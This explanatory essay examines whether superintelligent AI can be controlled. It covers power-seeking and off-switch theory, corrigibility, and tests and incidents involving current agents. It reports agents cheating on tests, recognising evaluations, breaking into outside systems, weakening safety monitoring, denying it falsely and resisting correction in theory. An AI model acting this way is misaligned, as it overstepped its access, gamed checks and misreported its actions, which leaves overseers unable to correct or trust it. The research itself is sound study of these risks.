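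Forecasters also react to the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters. Nearly all of those who changed their forecasts in 2025 moved to later dates, and everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. These shared shifts may be reasonable responses to new evidence, but they mean that agreement among ten forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions would be.

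### What a median tells a planner

A median date of 2050 means that the forecaster considers an arrival before 2050 as likely as a later one. The median alone doesn't show how likely a much earlier arrival is. A government that heard only Erdil's median of 2040 might think it had fourteen years to prepare, but Erdil also sees a one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029.

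Planners should base their decisions on how long preparations take rather than on the 2050 median. If writing a treaty or developing a reliable safety method would take 13 years, they need to know the chance that the machine arrives within 13 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put that chance at roughly 20% for their milestone, after accounting for the possibility that it never comes this century. Whether 20% justifies starting now depends on the cost of the work and the damage it could prevent.

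The possibility that superintelligence arrives after the median date matters as well. A safety method designed for the AI systems of 2027 may be useless for those of 2060, and a company that spends everything expecting superintelligence by 2030 could go bankrupt before it arrives. Rewording the question can move the same researchers' forecast by 17 years, so a plan that works only if the median is right is a poor one.

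## Is control of a more capable machine possible in principle?

Control of a more capable machine is probably possible in principle, though nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of machine would have reason to interfere with their own off switches, and that no procedure can check every possible program for safety. But engineers don't have to build those kinds of machine or run every possible program. Still, no theorem provides a design that is both highly capable and reliably open to correction.

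### Too slow to intervene

People could lose control of a machine that does nothing to resist them. In 1960, Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake. Wiener also compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are.

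This problem has since grown. The 10,000 agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did about a century of work in 88 hours. Following every step as it happened would have taken thousands of people working in shifts.

Wiener also compared such machines to slaves. Slaveholders want a slave to be both clever enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up controlling their duller Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a slave already has his own aims, whereas engineers have some influence over a machine's aims. Showing that machines would resist control requires a reason that applies even if nobody gives them a desire for freedom.

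### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom generalised it in 2012 as instrumental convergence. Written out with its premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. A capable machine chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals.
2. Whatever its goals are, it will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running, keeps the same goals and gains resources.
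3. It is capable enough to work this out and to act on it.
4. Nothing else among its goals outweighs the advantage.
5. So it will tend to resist shutdown and correction, and to acquire resources.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the extreme example of a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, rejected the conclusion, arguing that a machine has no reason to preserve itself unless somebody builds in a drive to do so, and that people who fear otherwise are imagining machines as if they were human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts Russell's answer that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with no survival instinct would still have a reason to stay on until it had delivered the coffee.

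LeCun is right about many machines. Deep Blue evaluated only chess moves, so it never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though being unplugged would have lost it the game. Russell's point applies to machines whose plans account for the wider world, including the people who might switch them off. An assistant that runs errands or manages a project has to plan this way, so leaving out a survival instinct doesn't guarantee that it will let people switch it off.

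The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To conclude that machines will disempower humanity because power is useful, one also has to show that they would care very little about the people in their way.

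Russell imagines somebody asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which refused and explained that the goal was to save lives without causing needless harm. So a language model can recognise a mistake that Russell's imagined machine would make. That is encouraging, but a model that can describe what people want may still have learned to do something else.

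### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the argument mathematically. It studies an agent in a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and rules for how each action moves the agent between them. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent takes the actions that earn the most reward over time.

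Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states. One is "switched off", and the agent can reach any of the other three by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. "Switched off" has the highest reward in only six of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown, the agent would avoid it in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments.

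The theorems extend this kind of counting to more complicated environments. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then at least as many orderings favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. By this measure, an agent usually has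 more power if it stays on.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it behaves optimally, which no real system does in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the last assumption, covering a wide range of decision-making procedures whose target can be changed, whether or not they are optimal. The claim that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

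The most doubtful step is the inference from what most reward functions favour to what a real machine will probably do. The theorems count every ordering of rewards equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues concede this, and add that rewards without bad side effects may still be hard to specify. Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how many states the modeller includes. If the modeller replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Nobody would expect a real machine to go there just because the modeller added more states, so the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

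The theorems derive a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming any human-like instinct, which answers one of LeCun's points. How likely a trained system is to have this tendency depends on what training does to its goals, which the theorems don't model.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

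Suppose the machine believes that the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, she sometimes blocks a good plan and sometimes allows a bad one:

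0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

Deferring is still the best option, and in this example it remains so until she is wrong about 43% of the time. Beyond that, the machine would do better to switch itself off. But if the machine is certain that its plan is worth +10, acting scores 10 and deferring to the same person scores only 9, because she would stop a good plan one time in ten.

| Option | Unsure, person never errs | Unsure, person errs 10% of the time | Certain of +10, person errs 10% of the time |
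|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 6 | 4.6 | 9 |

A machine has a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what people want and treats their decision about whether to switch it off as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine never loses by deferring to a person who judges correctly, and that it gains if its plan could turn out either good or bad. If the machine treated being switched off as a random event, it would have no positive reason to wait for the person's decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human mistakes.

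It isn't always desirable for a machine to defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But a much more capable machine could apply the same calculation to all humans and ignore their attempts to shut it down.

### A machine that has learned enough

In the example, the machine starts out 60% confident in its plan. Its confidence may rise if it can also learn about people by watching them or reading what they write. If the person overseeing it errs 10% of the time, the machine does better to bypass her once its confidence exceeds about 95%. At 96%, acting without her scores 8.8 and deferring to her scores 8.56. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which the machine accepts correction only while it has something to learn from it.

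This is dangerous because the machine might have learned the wrong thing by then. An off switch is most useful when a machine is confidently mistaken, which is when this kind of machine would disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

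Engineers could keep the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew when the machine had more options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers another problem, which arises when the person and the machine see different things. A person who reasons perfectly might still stop a good plan because she lacks a fact that the machine has.

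The machine has reason to accept correction while it is uncertain. For people to keep control, it must still accept correction as it becomes more confident.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong proposed making acceptance of correction a design goal in its own right. They called it corrigibility. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises their conditions, a corrigible system

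- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them,
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
- preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

One way to meet the first condition is to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its work and 0 for being off. Engineers could add a bonus of 10 when somebody presses the shutdown button, so the machine would gain nothing by preventing the press. But the bonus has to be exactly right. With a bonus of 9 the machine would still block the button, and with 11 it would press the button itself. In a real task the value of carrying on changes from moment to moment, and the bonus would have to change with it.

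Even a perfectly indifferent machine wouldn't be fully corrigible, because it would have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button or to put one in a new machine that it designed. Obeying an instruction to shut down may not be enough either, since a machine could switch itself off and leave copies of itself running. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also covers any subagents the system has created.

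In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about the problem of the exact bonus. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the results of touching the button, not the act itself. Under these conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one. Most agents with work to do will prefer one outcome or the other.

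Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when he says so. Likewise, a machine might want to continue its work but stop when asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Thornley's conclusion therefore need not apply to a well-behaved machine. But the objection assumes that the machine already cares about people's wishes, and an off switch is supposed to work when engineers have failed to make it care.

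Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference that causes the problem. His agent has preferences only between possible futures of the same length. It would rather collect three coins than two before being switched off on Tuesday, but it has no preference between any future that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Friday. Blocking the shutdown button usually takes effort, which leaves less for collecting coins however long the agent runs, so the agent has no reason to do it.

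In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents in this way on small grids where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths l with

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two possible game lengths, the neutrality score is highest when the agent chooses each equally often. The agents learned to score close to this maximum, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time each game lasted.

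Thorstad argues that an agent neutral about how long it runs gives up a lot of value. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, and adding more coins to the long game wouldn't make it extend the game more often. Many valuable tasks also require a system to keep itself going, for example by recharging a battery. Some of the lost reward is intended, because an agent that will do anything for a longer game is the kind that resists shutdown. In the experiments, engineers trained this neutrality into agents on a grid, but it is unknown whether it would survive in a system that can reason about its own training.

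### The halting problem

If nobody can guarantee that a machine will accept correction, people might instead run only machines they have first checked are harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checker can correctly judge whether every program is harmless. The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

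1. Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it would always finish and would always say correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T halts, and otherwise it does none.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its answer reveals whether T halts.
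5. This would work for every T, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

The proof is correct, and its result is a special case of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

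To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible. In practice, they say, people would at best face an error rate that can be made as small as they like but never zero. The preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had called containment impossible, without the word "total".

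### Why the proof doesn't rule out control

Soon after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which stresses that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, we can fully predict what a program will do if it prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

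Alfonseca and colleagues' own example supports this reply. They compare finding harmful programs to finding "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all. In 2021 about 40 programs with five internal states were unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled every case of that size with a computer-checked proof. The problem gets harder without limit as the programs get larger, but people can still decide particular cases.

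The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because most software can't look for ways around its restrictions. A tiny chance of error may therefore matter much more with a superintelligence.

A safety checker doesn't have to approve every safe program. It could approve only those it can prove safe within, say, an hour, and reject the rest. Such a checker could avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it would also reject many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. This doesn't rule out a checker that is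 infallible and tractable but incomplete. The important question is then whether any highly capable system would pass, which the halting problem doesn't settle.

CSER suggests building AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is difficult, since an AI agent that writes and runs its own code is useful largely because it isn't restricted to a fixed list of programs. Engineers can still restrict what such code does or how long it runs.

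### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of a time limit. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always finishes. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might run forever, but engineers can add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. If the inputs also have a fixed length, someone could in principle test every one.

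In practice, nobody could check every possible input. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, has 2^1000 possible values, or about 10^301. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need more than 10^250 seconds to go through them. Melo and colleagues propose filtering the outputs instead. A second program, the judge, examines each output, and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless default.

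The whole system is then guaranteed to satisfy the judge, so the problem becomes writing a good judge. Melo and colleagues admit that this is the main difficulty, and that a machine that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. Its effects can continue after it halts. A program that runs for one second could send out the design of a dangerous virus, and the judge would have to recognise the danger before anyone built the virus. Doing so takes knowledge of biology and people that no theorem about programs can supply.

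Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by including in the machine's language an instruction that harms humans. But real harm depends on the world as well as the program. For example, the same instructions for mixing two chemicals might save a patient in a hospital and kill someone in a kitchen.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for years that people can't control superintelligence at all. In 2012 he wrote that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy thinks anyone who believes otherwise should have to prove it.

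He uses a self-driving car to distinguish several kinds of control. If the passenger says "stop", a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more discretion waits for a safe place, or works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to one. A car with the most discretion decides what is good for the passenger without waiting for an order. Explicit control can be dangerous because the machine takes orders literally, but giving the machine more discretion leaves the person with less control.

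This trade-off is real, but it doesn't make control impossible. People manage similar trade-offs with employees and pilots, and a passenger can let the car choose where to stop while keeping the right to change its destination. Yampolskiy also argues that no machine can follow every order, because an order to disobey can be obeyed only by disobeying it. This is true, but it applies only to contradictory orders. People can control a light switch even though it can't be on and off at the same time.

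Other general impossibility arguments also set a very high standard for control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. Correcting or stopping a system requires much less. For example, people can close a chess program that plays better than any human, even though they can't predict its moves. Showing that this weaker control is impossible would require an argument about whether the machine would let people correct or stop it, which the theorems about what programs can compute don't provide.

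Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The failure of the impossibility arguments doesn't show that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. If one serious failure could be permanent, even a small error rate might be unacceptable. For example, a machine with a 0.1% chance each year of permanently escaping control would have an almost 10% chance of doing so within a century.

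### What is proved and what is argued

| Subject | Proved | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | In certain models, most orderings of rewards favour avoiding shutdown | Training would produce such goals in real machines |
| Off-switch game | An uncertain machine has reason to defer to a person who judges well | Engineers could keep it suitably uncertain as it learned |
| Shutdown button | Agents that meet Thornley's conditions interfere with the button if they prefer one outcome | Capable machines would meet those conditions |
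| Harm-checking | No checker is right about every program | No useful superintelligence could pass a cautious checker |
| Yampolskiy's case | No machine can follow contradictory orders | People couldn't keep the ability to correct or stop a superintelligence |

The best reason to think that control is possible comes from Bostrom, who is better known for arguing that it would be hard. He claims that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence could have the goal of remaining open to correction, and it would try to stay correctable because it would usually have reason to preserve its goals. But his claim also implies that a vast number of other goals are possible, and that greater intelligence wouldn't by itself lead a machine to the right one. Engineers would have to give the machine that goal and confirm that they had succeeded.

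## What do tests of present AI systems show about control?

Tests show that today's AI agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, and that supervising a system gets harder as it becomes more capable than its supervisor. These tests can't show whether people could control a superintelligence, and they may misrepresent even the systems tested.

### Why the evidence is imperfect

None of the systems tested is superintelligent. If a model leaves its off switch alone, it may be open to correction, or it may just be unable to interfere. Failures are ambiguous too, since an agent that breaks a rule because it misread the instructions might stop once it became more capable.

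Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model would cheat on 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it cheat only 1% of the time. Training can cause this difference in behaviour if it rewards a model for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

There is some evidence that models notice when they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, and sided with the user. It also cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although it never wrote anything about one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)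 lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The people supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than it is. Nobody can test this situation directly yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model. The experiment, carried out at OpenAI, had three steps.

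1. Train a small model on correct answers to some task. Then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

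If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues think this works because a large model has already learned a lot in pretraining, so it needs the labels mainly to identify the task people want done. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

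Adding a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers helped further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method works by making the student defer less to its teacher, which helps if the student knows the right answer but is dangerous if it is confidently wrong about what people want.

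The other two tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved the chess results. The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the chain of models didn't help. This is the most worrying result for control, because developers use such predictions to train their assistants.

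Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find better methods. They also gave two reasons why their experiment might be too easy. Future models will probably know a lot about how people make mistakes, so they would find human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. The students had also learned from text in which people perform these tasks well, but future models may have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from.

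Later studies found similar limits. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a newer training method improved results more when the teacher and student models were closer in size. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between supervisor and system widens.

Unfamiliar situations are another problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an experiment in which the teacher labeled images with kinds of distortion it hadn't trained on. The student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds. People supervising a superintelligence would presumably face unfamiliar situations often.

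The method works to some extent for agents that act over many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports that a strong model trained on a weak model's imperfect attempts consistently beat the weak model. Theoretical results are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, three common approaches fall short of what good supervision requires. It proposes an alternative that does better in theory but is impractical. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits mainly to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model on the weak model's labels for too long.

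### Learning to please the grader

In all these experiments the student was trying to give right answers. A model might instead learn to give whatever answer earns a reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, usually another program. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the developers' aims acts the same way as one that pursues reward.

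Højmark and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart.

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
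3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases but was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

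They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in one training run that included no safety training. Some documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the snapshots' behaviour changed much less over the run.

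In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early snapshot, and about 68 times as high for the late one. The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents, so learning that honesty was advantageous is what changed its behaviour. A second test, which gave the models a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

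These were unfinished models without safety training. Højmark and colleagues claim only to have measured behaviour on these kinds of task. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The researchers also can't rule out that the wording of the documents favoured one party.

Still, the result helps explain how a model could seem controllable without being so. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves well while the grader is present and judges well. If nobody is grading, or the grader is easily fooled, the model no longer has that reason to do what people want. Punishing it for a particular misdeed might only teach it that graders check for that misdeed. A model could fail in these ways without resisting shutdown, which is the behavior that the theory of power-seeking is about.

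### How often agents cheat

AI systems that pursue reward instead of the intended goal often cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent freed up space on a shared system by deleting a file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

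The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
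| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. But Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. The wide spread suggests that making models capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat, and that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

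The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model of AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the researchers blamed training methods. When users challenged the models about the rule-breaking, the models admitted less than half the time that it was wrong.

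If agents cheated on even 0.8% of a million daily tasks, that would be 8,000 cases a day. Most would be trivial, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that a model that cheats on minor tasks is also a warning about situations where more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this view. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

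Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The share of agents that cheated was 33% before they could see any of their teammates' work and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected was of limited help, since most agents still copied it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Even a supervisor who catches every cheat may therefore need to keep other agents from seeing them.

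### Incidents outside the tests

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking a test gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says they were trying to find out how the test would be graded. This looks a lot like the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured, except that it had real victims.

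*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. It took place in January, and the company found it only after discovering more records in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. People can't correct a system if they don't know what it has done, and in this case finding out took more than six months.

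Both companies disclosed more cases in October. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, according to Fortune.

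Fortune also reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

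AI safety researchers have largely seen these incidents as a crisis of alignment, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity. Both views have some merit. Better-secured test environments would have prevented the break-ins that followed a configuration error. But better security wouldn't explain why an agent went looking for the grading scheme, and agents have to leave secure environments to do useful work.

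The incidents are also hard to convert into a rate of misbehavior because companies choose what to search and what to publish. The 19 published cases may reflect careful searching as much as bad behavior by agents.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

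OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that alignment tests can detect a problem, that a company will sometimes give up a product launch because of one, and that a newer model can behave worse than the one before it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a journalist credits OpenAI but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

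GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the newer model may have become better at recognising when it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

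### METR's verdict

In October 2025 Anthropic described the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In its August 2026 report, which covers models up to 15 July, the company raised its rating from very low to low.

METR reviewed that conclusion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

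The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An AI system might be safe because it can't cause a catastrophe, because people would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. The first reason gets weaker as systems become more capable, whether or not they become less likely to try.

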